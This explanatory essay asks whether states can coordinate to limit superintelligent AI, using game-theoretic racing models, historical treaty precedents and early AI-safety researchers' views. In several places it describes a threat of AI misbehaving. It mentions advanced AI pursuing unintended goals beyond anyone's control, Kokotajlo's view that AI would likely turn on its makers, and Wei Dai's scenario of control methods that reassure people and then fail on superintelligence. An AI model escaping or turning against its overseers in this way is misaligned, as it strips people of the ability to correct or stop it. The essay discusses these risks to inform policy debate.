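# Can States Agree to Limit Advanced AI? The Dispute Among AI Safety Researchers over Whether Pessimism Is Premature

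## Two views of whether states can agree to limit AI

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to halt or slow work on the most capable AI systems, much as arms-control treaties commit them to limit their missiles. No such agreement exists, although the United States and China held talks about AI in 2026. The proposals discussed here concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Their supporters fear loss of control, in which advanced AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. "Coordination" is the usual shorthand for states jointly limiting or slowing AI development, whether by treaty or by a looser arrangement.

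Researchers who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously disagree about whether states can agree to limit it. Many expect that states never will. Others think it is too early to conclude this. They argue that few leaders yet understand the danger, so no government has seriously tried, and the lack of a treaty is therefore weak evidence that one is impossible. This disagreement affects what researchers work on. Those who have given up on coordination will work on making AI safe during a race, while those who have not may try to persuade governments to stop racing.

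### Why many researchers expect no agreement

Chatham House, the London policy institute, holds that binding coordination on many aspects of AI is currently "close to impossible". Private companies control the leading models and the computing power behind them, the United States and China both treat AI as the way to geopolitical dominance, and middle powers such as the United Kingdom are relying on it for growth. The institute expects rapid progress only after a crisis, as nuclear safety norms followed Chernobyl and tighter bank rules followed the 2008 crash. Its argument covers AI governance in general, including frozen financial markets and runaway weapons, but the forecast also applies to limits on advanced AI.

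Chatham House foresees a reactive agreement, which states make in response to a harm or crisis. Campaigners against superintelligence want a preventive agreement, which states would make before any such harm occurs. The difference matters more for superintelligence than for banking, because a full loss of control might leave nobody able to negotiate. A reactive agreement on superintelligence would therefore have to follow a warning shot, a harmful event short of catastrophe that shows decision-makers the danger is real.

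Three different predictions can lead someone to this pessimism, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

The simplest reason for pessimism is that elite awareness of the danger might stay low until it is too late to act. Elite awareness is how far heads of government, ministers, legislators and their advisers know of the loss-of-control argument and take it seriously.

A darker prediction is that governments that do notice will race, because the capabilities that make superintelligence frightening also make it desirable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects it to confer a decisive military advantage, and a state that believes him would be reluctant to let a rival build it first. Katzke and Futerman, who favour cooperation, illustrate this reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Suppose the United States is on the brink of superintelligence and puts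 the chance of losing control of it at 10%. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, and it regards Chinese military supremacy as no better than loss of control. A government that cares above all about its own survival would then build superintelligence, since a 10% risk is lower than a 20% risk.

Other pessimists doubt that an agreement would work even among willing states. It would need verification, so that each party could check that the others were complying. The natural thing to monitor is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. These pessimists fear breakout, in which a party secretly or suddenly resumes development that the agreement forbids. The compliant parties could then act only within a response window, before the violator's advantage became decisive. Katzke and Futerman cite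 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring close enough to prove compliance can also expose secrets on which a state's security depends. Diplomats might also need longer to conclude a treaty than engineers need to build the AI it would forbid.

The claim that governments do not yet understand directly counters only the prediction that they will not notice. A minister who learns that superintelligence is near may want it sooner. Understanding also would not reveal a hidden data centre, though frightened governments might accept inspections that complacent ones would refuse.

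### Why others call the pessimism premature

Those who disagree argue that the lack of a treaty is not evidence that states can't agree to one. States whose leaders see no danger in AI have no reason to limit it, so one would expect them not to act whether or not coordination is feasible.

Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what specifically is supposed to make coordination difficult. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are among the people racing to build advanced AI while warning that it is a huge danger. They lead AI companies and have money, power and unusual skill at getting their way, and Grace asks whether a pause they jointly decided on would really fail. China's leader would also have to agree, but she asks whether anyone thinks he can't be reached, doesn't care about his own country's safety, or wants nothing the others could offer.

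These questions put some of the burden of proof back on the pessimists, but Grace's example can also support the pessimists. The four executives already say that the danger is enormous, and they race anyway. Grace takes this to show that they have not really tried to stop, while a pessimist will take it to show that informed governments would race too. This had changed a little by September 2026, when, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Amodei publicly called for slowing the development of capabilities and the other three voiced support.

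*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more confident answer. It describes building superintelligence as global suicide and argues that states that understood this would have little reason to break a treaty, because "They don't want to die either". It adds that an alliance of worried powers could change the incentives of a state whose leader did not understand. The argument is strong if leaders come to share the book's near-certainty of disaster, but it is less clear whether it holds if they believe the risk is 5% or 10%.

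The optimists make a more modest claim about verification. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) draft an agreement that they believe would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but they add that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Katzke and Futerman also consider political will a greater barrier than the technical problems. They argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other states can see, but concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less compute.

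That leaves the prediction that informed governments will race. Optimists reply that it misdescribes the incentives, and a simple game theory model shows when this reply is right.

### A game of racing and restraint

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. Two countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If either races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. If no catastrophe occurs, a country that races alone gets 10, two racing countries get 5 each, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 1. If both hold back, there is no risk, and each gets 6.

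A country that races alone thus gets 10 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 100 with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

| A country's choice | The other's choice | Expected payoff | If *p* = 1% | If *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Race | Hold back | 10 − 110*p* | 8.9 | −12 |
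| Hold back | Race | 1 − 101*p* | −0.01 | −19.2 |
| Race | Race | 5 − 105*p* | 3.95 | −16 |

If the other country holds back, racing has an expected payoff of 10 − 110*p*, which beats the 6 from mutual restraint only when *p* is below 4/110, about 3.6%. If the other country races, racing is better than holding back by 4(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever the risk is below 100%.

So below 3.6%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each side would gain by breaking the promise even if it fully trusted the other.

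Above 3.6% the countries are in an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Each wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither country gains by switching on its own, so a shared fear of catastrophe does not by itself end a race.

In published models built on quite different assumptions, the prospects for cooperation depend on the risks that states share. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares the shared harm from a hurried project with the expected gain from hurrying while the rival does not. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain is larger and a coordination game when the harm is larger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path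 to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

The switch point depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at 50% if the two are equally large, 10% if catastrophe is nine times as large, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as large. The post treats nine as a conservative ratio. One reader objected that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make winning worth far more and raise the switch point. Nobody knows what ratio an actual head of government has in mind, and the 3.6% in the invented game has no value as a forecast.

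### When only one side believes

In the table, both countries hold the same belief about *p*. Abraham and colleagues also assume this and leave differing beliefs to later work. Suppose instead that country A puts the risk at 1% and country B at 20%.

A races because it expects to do better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A expects 8.9 from racing and 6 from holding back. If B races, A expects 3.95 from racing and roughly 0 from holding back. B would much prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 6 to it, but it can work out that A will race. B then expects −16 if it races and −19.2 if it holds back, so it races too. This choice is rational even though B thinks the race has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe. Persuading B's leaders that the danger was real has not prevented the race, because A's leaders were not persuaded.

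For restraint to hold, both countries must believe in the danger, and each must know that the other does. If both put the risk at 20% but B wrongly thinks A still puts it at 1%, B will expect A to race and will race too. If A foresees this, it will do the same. Abraham and colleagues go further and require common knowledge, in which each side also knows that the other knows, and so on.

"Know" is a little too strong, however. At *p* = 20%, a country in the invented game should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 15% likely to do the same. At *p* = 5% that figure rises to about 72%, and near the 3.6% threshold it is close to certainty. The two sides therefore need less trust in each other when they are more frightened. This is the reasoning behind Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. It also implies that the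 claim is weakest for governments that are only mildly worried.

### What the game leaves out

The invented game assumes that the risk is the same whether one country races or both do, and changing this assumption can change the result. Suppose B thinks that A racing alone carries a 20% risk but that a second racer would raise it above about 23%. B then does better to hold back even though A races, but the restraint is not mutual. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which one side's caution does reduce the danger, because a careful winner avoids catastrophe. With two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about who would win, a mutual pause is stable in this model once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above roughly 8.9 times, a state pauses even if its rival races,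 which never happens in the invented game.

Verification is also missing, since the countries choose once and neither can watch the other, cheat in secret or respond to cheating. Fudenberg and Koh study two competing firms that adjust their speed continuously, and think their results may also apply to the United States and China. They find that only racing is possible when risk is low, either racing or pacing when it is moderate, and only pacing when it is high. Pacing is harder to sustain if the firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Alarm about catastrophe therefore has to be considered together with each side's ability to see what the other is doing.

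Finally, the game leaves out third parties. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would shrink the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. They also point out that a state is not a single player, because an American government faces an election every four years, and what helps it win may differ from what the country needs over decades. A president could accept the 20% figure, trust that Beijing does too, and still lose votes by holding back.

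## How awareness of danger led, or failed to lead, to earlier treaties

Past attempts to limit dangerous technologies provide a rough test of the claim that states will agree to limits once their leaders understand a danger. Six of seven well-known attempts produced an agreement. The year leaders began to take each danger seriously is partly a matter of judgement, since they rarely all change their minds at once.

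| Attempt | Specialists knew | Leaders took it seriously | Agreement | What closed the gap | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Before 1914 | 1919 | 1922 | Cost, and voters' dislike of military spending | Until 1936 |
| Baruch Plan | 1944 | 1945, and only in part | None | Nothing did | Never began |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | By 1954 | 1958 | 1963 | Fallout, the Cuban crisis, and leaving out underground tests | Still in force |
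| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1944 | 1961–64 | 1968 | A superpower interest in keeping others out | Still in force, but weakened |
| Biological Weapons Convention | By 1925 | 1969 | 1972 | Low military value, and no inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it for some two decades |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | 1985 | 1987 | The ozone hole, and substitutes | Still in force |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2002 | 2006 | 2015 | Sanctions relief in exchange for limits that inspectors could check | US left in 2018 |

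In all six successful cases, leaders took the danger seriously before signing a treaty. That is only weak evidence that awareness is necessary, because nobody negotiates a treaty against a danger they don't believe in. Once leaders believed in the danger, agreement took between two and nine years, and in four of the six cases persuading them had taken longer than reaching agreement did. These delays are more informative, and they are roughly what people who call pessimism about AI premature would expect. The Baruch Plan is harder for them to explain, because it failed even though leaders took the danger of nuclear weapons seriously.

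### Awareness without agreement

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt that the atomic bomb would start an arms race unless states controlled it jointly. Both leaders heard this a year before the first bomb exploded, and the bombing of Hiroshima then showed everyone else the danger. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan that the US State Department had by March 1946, written by consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. A United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. It would spread its plants among countries so that no state would be far behind if the scheme collapsed, and the United States would hand over its bombs as the last step.

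Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the proposal, made it harsher. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters, threaten violators with swift punishment, and begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The survey would have let the United States learn what uranium the Soviet Union had and then withdraw. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the secrecy of their research, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to commit itself. The Soviet counterproposal was biased the other way. It would have kept the veto and made the United States destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect.

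OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, dates the vote on Baruch's plan to 31 December 1946. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention ended the plan's chances.

American officials knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, but Zaidi and Dafoe find that most worried too little about an arms race, largely because they expected to win it. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually estimated twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

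Stalin seemed to fear neither the bomb nor the arms race. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in August 1945 he launched a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for international inspection, a few weeks after a scientific adviser pointed out that the Soviet side appeared to oppose any verification. But Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

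An optimist could therefore say that the plan failed because neither side's leaders feared the race itself. Zaidi and Dafoe give this some support. They think that radically greater worry about an arms race among leaders is one of the few changes that might have saved international control. However, they list this as a distant possibility, alongside Stalin dying in 1945. They call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that better-informed policymaking alone would have been enough. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington could also have shown American bombers where to strike, the conflict between monitoring and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

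*Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the plan's failure on states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and describes what they give up in arms control as largely symbolic. That description seems wrong for 1946, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal the location of its mines and laboratories to a rival that had the only atomic bombs.

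Greater alarm could also have led to war. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that greater alarm about Soviet progress, combined with better intelligence about Soviet facilities, could have made a preventive strike a realistic option. People who want leaders to fear a rival's AI project run a similar risk, since frightened governments could attack instead of negotiating.

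### Cost, rivals and visible harm

The Washington Naval Treaty had little to do with a new understanding of danger. The League of Nations' founding document had already called for fewer armaments in 1919, but the naval powers kept building battleships. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that reasonable argument had failed to stop the race, and that the treaty came only when political incentives changed, because Britain could no longer afford to compete and America had little need for more ships. According to a U.S. Navy history, President Harding also hoped to build political capital from arms limitation, which was a popular cause, and European governments faced a similar public distaste for military spending.

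Japan accepted a smaller fleet than its rivals, under a ratio of 5:5:3 for America, Britain and Japan. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the head of Japan's delegation saw an advantage in this, since the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japan. The treaty limited battleships, which are hard to hide, but not cruisers, and the powers promptly began racing to build them. It also had no means of enforcement. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

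Self-interest also explains much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Ireland made the first such proposal at the United Nations in October 1958, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. By 1963 President Kennedy was warning that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020) says that the United States also feared its own nuclear-armed allies might drag it into a catastrophic war, while the Soviet Union realised after China's first test in 1964 that several nuclear powers could soon border its territory. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* records that the two superpowers put forward identical drafts in August 1967.

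The NPT is probably the best evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate against a shared danger. Nine countries had nuclear weapons in 2025, far fewer than Kennedy feared. But the treaty mainly restrained countries other than its two principal drafters, which kept their arsenals and accepted only a general duty to pursue disarmament. A treaty on superintelligence would have to restrain the leading countries themselves. American officials also saw a loophole before the signing, now known as the breakout problem, a term applied to AI decades later. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (National Security Archive, 2008) quotes their warning that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build a bomb.

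The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a better example of leaders acting on a scientific warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and break down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans within a few years, but producers resisted wider limits, and in March 1985 governments agreed only to a framework convention with no binding cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC production and use, before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic loss.

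The Montreal Protocol is the closest of the seven to a preventive agreement, because the cancers and crop damage people feared were still mostly in the future. It needed economic incentives as well as a frightening discovery. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A company that expects to sell the replacement has much less reason to fight a ban. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, and a later fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

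### What the parties could check

Visible harm also began the process that led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini, in the Pacific, with almost twice the expected force. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* recounts that the fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and to the people of a nearby atoll. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the Commission's own studies raised questions about fallout in food.

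Both superpowers stopped testing in late 1958 and began negotiating, but disagreement over inspections held up the talks for years. A conference of experts had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Telling a small underground test from an earthquake might require a visit to the site, and the two sides could not agree how many visits to allow. The Americans first asked for 20 a year and came down to eight or ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept no more than three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

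Meanwhile the pause in testing collapsed. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union held 31 tests in three months in 1961, including the largest explosion in history. Shortly before that, seven years after the accident at Bikini, a Gallup poll had found that Americans favoured testing by two to one. Fear of fallout had evidently not displaced the public's fear of falling behind the Soviet Union.

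The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 renewed Kennedy's and Khrushchev's interest in a test ban treaty, but it did not settle the argument about inspections. The negotiators avoided that dispute by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space from outside the other's territory, so no inspector had to enter the Soviet Union. Once both sides accepted a limited ban, the talks took only 12 days. The United States had first suggested such a ban in 1959, but Khrushchev had rejected it until the spring of 1963. His growing quarrel with China may have helped change his mind, since Kennedy's envoy thought he wanted to isolate China as the power that refused to sign.

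This solution had drawbacks. France and China went on testing in the atmosphere for years, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers' arms programmes by making underground tests routine. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the lesson from the Baruch Plan that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. The test ban fits that lesson, but a partial agreement on AI might drive the dangerous work somewhere harder to see. Moving nuclear tests underground still kept most fallout out of the air, whereas building a superintelligence in secret would not make it any safer.

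The Biological Weapons Convention avoided the inspection problem by not requiring inspections. President Nixon had renounced America's biological weapons in 1969, partly because they seemed to add little for a country with nuclear ones, so the United States gave up little by accepting the ban. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992. Soviet leaders understood how dangerous germs could be, and presumably wanted them for that reason.

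The Iran deal had much better verification and lasted less than three years in its original form. After Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz came to light in 2002, years of sanctions and talks led to a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. Leicht calls the deal exceedingly narrow but says that it had broad support, including from China and Russia, and that Iran mostly complied. Inspectors were still reporting compliance when Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and UN sanctions returned in September 2025. Washington still believed that an Iranian bomb would be dangerous, but the new president thought the deal was a bad one, and inspections cannot stop a government from withdrawing for that reason.

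The damage spread to the older treaty, the NPT. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the members' review in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran. It was the third failed review in a row, and experts said the treaty continues but with less legitimacy (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Khotcholava (2026), writing for the UN's disarmament research institute six months after the conference, found that the divisions persisted. New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February 2026.

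### How far the precedents apply to AI

Six agreements out of seven overstates how often states reach agreement, because famous treaties are a selected sample. Nobody keeps a list of the negotiations that never began, and states have built most kinds of weapon without any treaty limiting them. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single observation, which one large shock could have changed, and they advise learning more from how decision-makers behaved along the way than from the outcome. The cases are therefore better evidence of what helps or blocks an agreement than of how likely one is.

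In earlier cases, awareness of danger fairly consistently led governments to negotiate, but a treaty also needed something that made restraint affordable, and the better treaties had terms that the parties could check. AI compares badly on affordability. Battleships were so expensive that limiting them saved governments money, and CFC makers could sell a substitute. AI is already a major commercial technology, and private companies are developing most of it, whereas in the 1940s states owned the nuclear industry and its economic value was unclear. More capable AI generally earns more, and this could stay true until nobody can control it, in which case companies would see no warning in their accounts.

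The AI that an agreement would still allow is a partial substitute for more advanced systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who favours a deal between the United States and China, argues in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would transform society over 20 years on the scale of the internet. Governments could keep those benefits, but an agreement would still demand a bigger sacrifice than buying a different refrigerator, because they would give up whatever the next systems might earn.

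The military comparison with nuclear weapons is also unfavourable to an agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while AI has no obvious level at which more of it stops being useful. Two states with equally good AI may therefore each still want the next model, even though two states with secure nuclear arsenals can safely stop building. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect from abroad than progress in AI. And Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons, whereas the accident risks of AI are subtle, have to be argued from theory, and can sound far-fetched.

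States might agree to limit AI more readily than nuclear weapons because AI endangers its owner far more than a bomb does. A government can store thousands of warheads with little fear that they will attack it, but Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI systems would turn on their makers under current conditions. If he is right, a state that gives up superintelligence loses something that would probably have destroyed it, while a state that gives up the bomb loses some of its protection. He adds that a president could hardly use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of the United States, while superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics, so many people inside the leading country have their own reasons to want limits.

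Awareness of danger should matter more for AI than it did for the bomb, because AI endangers its owner. In 1946 a leader could fully understand nuclear weapons and still want them, as Stalin did. But AI's danger to its owner is also the hardest to see before it happens.

Kokotajlo prefers a different precedent, the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries went from near-enemies to constant cooperation between their staffs, even though they had little trust in each other and Soviet spies were inside the American bomb project. He expects a working AI agreement to look more like this than like a treaty that both sides sign before going home. The alliance is an encouraging example of how quickly rivals can change course, but it formed after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and Japan had bombed Pearl Harbor, so both countries already faced a visible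 military threat. The same two governments failed to agree on the Baruch Plan a little over a year after winning the war together.

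## 2008 to 2022: why researchers expected little from governments

Many researchers who feared losing control of AI gave up on governments before anyone had asked a government to do much about it. Between 2008 and 2022, states had no record of dealing with superintelligence, so these researchers reasoned mostly from theory and from how states had handled other dangers, ending with COVID-19.

### How many people have to cooperate

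Yudkowsky (2008), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out an influential version of the theory in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments. A unanimous strategy fails if even a few people refuse, and Yudkowsky thought such strategies were impossible.

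He thought slowing a dangerous technology would be difficult but would need only majority support, while halting one tends to require unanimous cooperation, which he considered impossible. He therefore did not rule out every form of coordination, but he warned that strategies that rely on a majority take decades and depend partly on luck and on a public already willing to listen. He added that history books mostly record the movements that had an impact. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but far easier than bringing about global political change.

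Yudkowsky also worried that AI might leave a careful majority unable to protect itself. If the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself, could quickly overpower everyone else, one reckless project would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He compared the eventual appearance of such a project to the ace of clubs turning up as cards are dealt from a deck. He concluded that someone had to build a safe AI before anyone else built one to a lower standard.

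Whether stopping AI requires unanimity depends on how easy superintelligence is to build. A treaty among states would be close to hopeless if anyone could build it on an ordinary computer, but a handful of governments could stop everybody else if it takes huge data centres full of chips that few companies can make. Yudkowsky has since allowed that a narrow supply chain for chips might make AI easier to control, as the scarcity of uranium did for nuclear weapons. But he added that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, produces more and more wealth right up to an unpredictable point of disaster.

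The theory shaped his institute's work. In October 2013 he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not particularly expect this to change, according to notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013). MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it", by which he meant that MIRI itself would solve the theoretical problems of safe AI.

### Whether the world's elites would cope

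Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, considered governments more directly in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). He asked whether the world could trust its top decision-makers to manage human-level AI without the special efforts that people like Yudkowsky thought necessary. He laid out a case for hope without endorsing it, and credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field.

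The argument that elites will handle AI well enough starts from the claim that they will probably take safety measures if they can see it coming. They probably will see it coming, the argument goes, because performance in fields such as vision, speech and games mostly improves smoothly, and tests that compare machines with people should come more often as AI approaches. It also holds that leaders can find the best expert opinion with simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes, and that early AI systems could help make later ones safe. If all this is right, elites should manage well enough, and could do so even in an arms race.

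The argument also relied on selfishness, which should be a stronger motive for reducing AI risk than for cutting carbon emissions. One reader objected that the incentives are just as bad in both cases, since a country that holds back bears the whole burden of doing so while everyone shares the danger. This is only partly right, because one country's emissions make a small difference to its own climate, while a country close to building superintelligence could greatly reduce the danger to its own people by stopping.

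In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser's own answer was "probably not". He thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning and that their safety measures would probably be insufficient. He also put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10%. The last worry has held up least well, since AI has improved in public for years. The other two concern how leaders respond to a warning, and in 2013 the only evidence on that came from other dangers.

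The follow-up also collected other people's opinions, which Muehlhauser warned were not representative of any group. The economist James Miller expected a race even among governments that understood the danger. He imagined the American and Chinese militaries in a prisoner's dilemma. In the invented game above, that dilemma arises only when the risk is low.

Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, was more optimistic than Miller about the incentives. She argued that somebody would have profited if Germany had won World War II with an atomic bomb, but nobody profits if AI escapes human control and kills everyone. Her argument is strongest when leaders think the risk is high, so she and Miller could each be right about different governments.

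Miller added that investors might back a dangerous AI company because it was dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a $1 stake has a 10% chance of paying $5 and otherwise pays nothing. The stake is worth 50 cents on average, so it is normally a bad bet. But if the company's failure would end the world, losing the dollar wouldn't matter, and the stake pays $5 in every future where money still matters. This reasoning works for a small investor, whose dollar barely affects whether the company goes ahead, but not for a government, whose decision to race changes the chance of disaster. Robin Hanson, another economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely without explaining why.

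Two of the people quoted were fairly hopeful. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, noted that states had used only two nuclear weapons in war despite building more than 10,000, and that even people who care nothing for the distant future would want to avoid dying in a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, now a well-known AI safety researcher, expected serious observers to see human-level AI coming well in advance, perhaps by years. He also expected that before each hard control problem, people would face slightly easier ones where failure had slightly smaller consequences, so they could learn as they went.

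Wei Dai, a cryptographer, was pessimistic even about a future of steady progress like this. He imagined that AI would seem to get safer as it became more capable, and that elites would then scramble at the last minute to slow it down, probably too late to matter. Anyone relying on visible signals could be badly misled, because methods such as rewards, trade and laws might control AI of roughly human ability, reassuring everyone, and then fail on a superintelligence.

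Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took hope from America's unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme afterwards.

Few of these people had much experience of government. One reader contrasted them with Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had met politicians and found them thoughtful and well-meaning, but thought they spent 90% of their effort on beating the other party. If Brin was right, how politicians treated AI would depend a good deal on whether it became a partisan issue.

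Muehlhauser himself remained open to a better outcome. In the World Economic Forum article *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014), he wrote that the world might pull together and solve the problem as it had with CFCs. He did not claim to know whether research on AI risk had reached the stage of CFC research by 1980, shortly before governments acted, or was closer to climate science in 1975, when a few scientists had assembled an initial case but there was no consensus.

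### Whether warning governments would start a race

Some researchers feared that telling governments about superintelligence would make things worse. Shulman (2011) argued that competition could lead states to accept obviously risky systems, and that the states that judged the risk lowest, or cared least about it, would be more likely to take the lead. More computing power would let AI systems work faster or in greater numbers, but would also make it infeasible for people to supervise them closely. A government that insisted on close supervision would therefore fall behind.

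*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, each of which can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. More teams, and more hostility between them, can increase the danger. The danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind knows that cutting corners could win it the race. Abraham and colleagues' requirement of common knowledge concerns whether each side knows that the other fears catastrophe. So a government might help by telling a rival how frightened it is, but make the race worse by revealing how close it is to finishing.

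This problem worried Brian Tomasik, who wrote *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches how to reduce future suffering. He expected powerful governments to take over AI research from companies such as Google once they grasped its military importance. He cited a discussion between the philosopher David Chalmers and cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. The group agreed that the US government would not prevent the creation of advanced AI, even knowing the risks, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

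A friend suggested to Tomasik that publicising the idea of an AI arms race might start one earlier. Tomasik took the concern seriously but leaned towards speaking publicly. He reasoned that super-powerful AI was already a familiar idea from films, and that governments could hardly design verification for a technology they did not understand. If they thought about the problem decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic. A government warned late may think it has no time left for talks.

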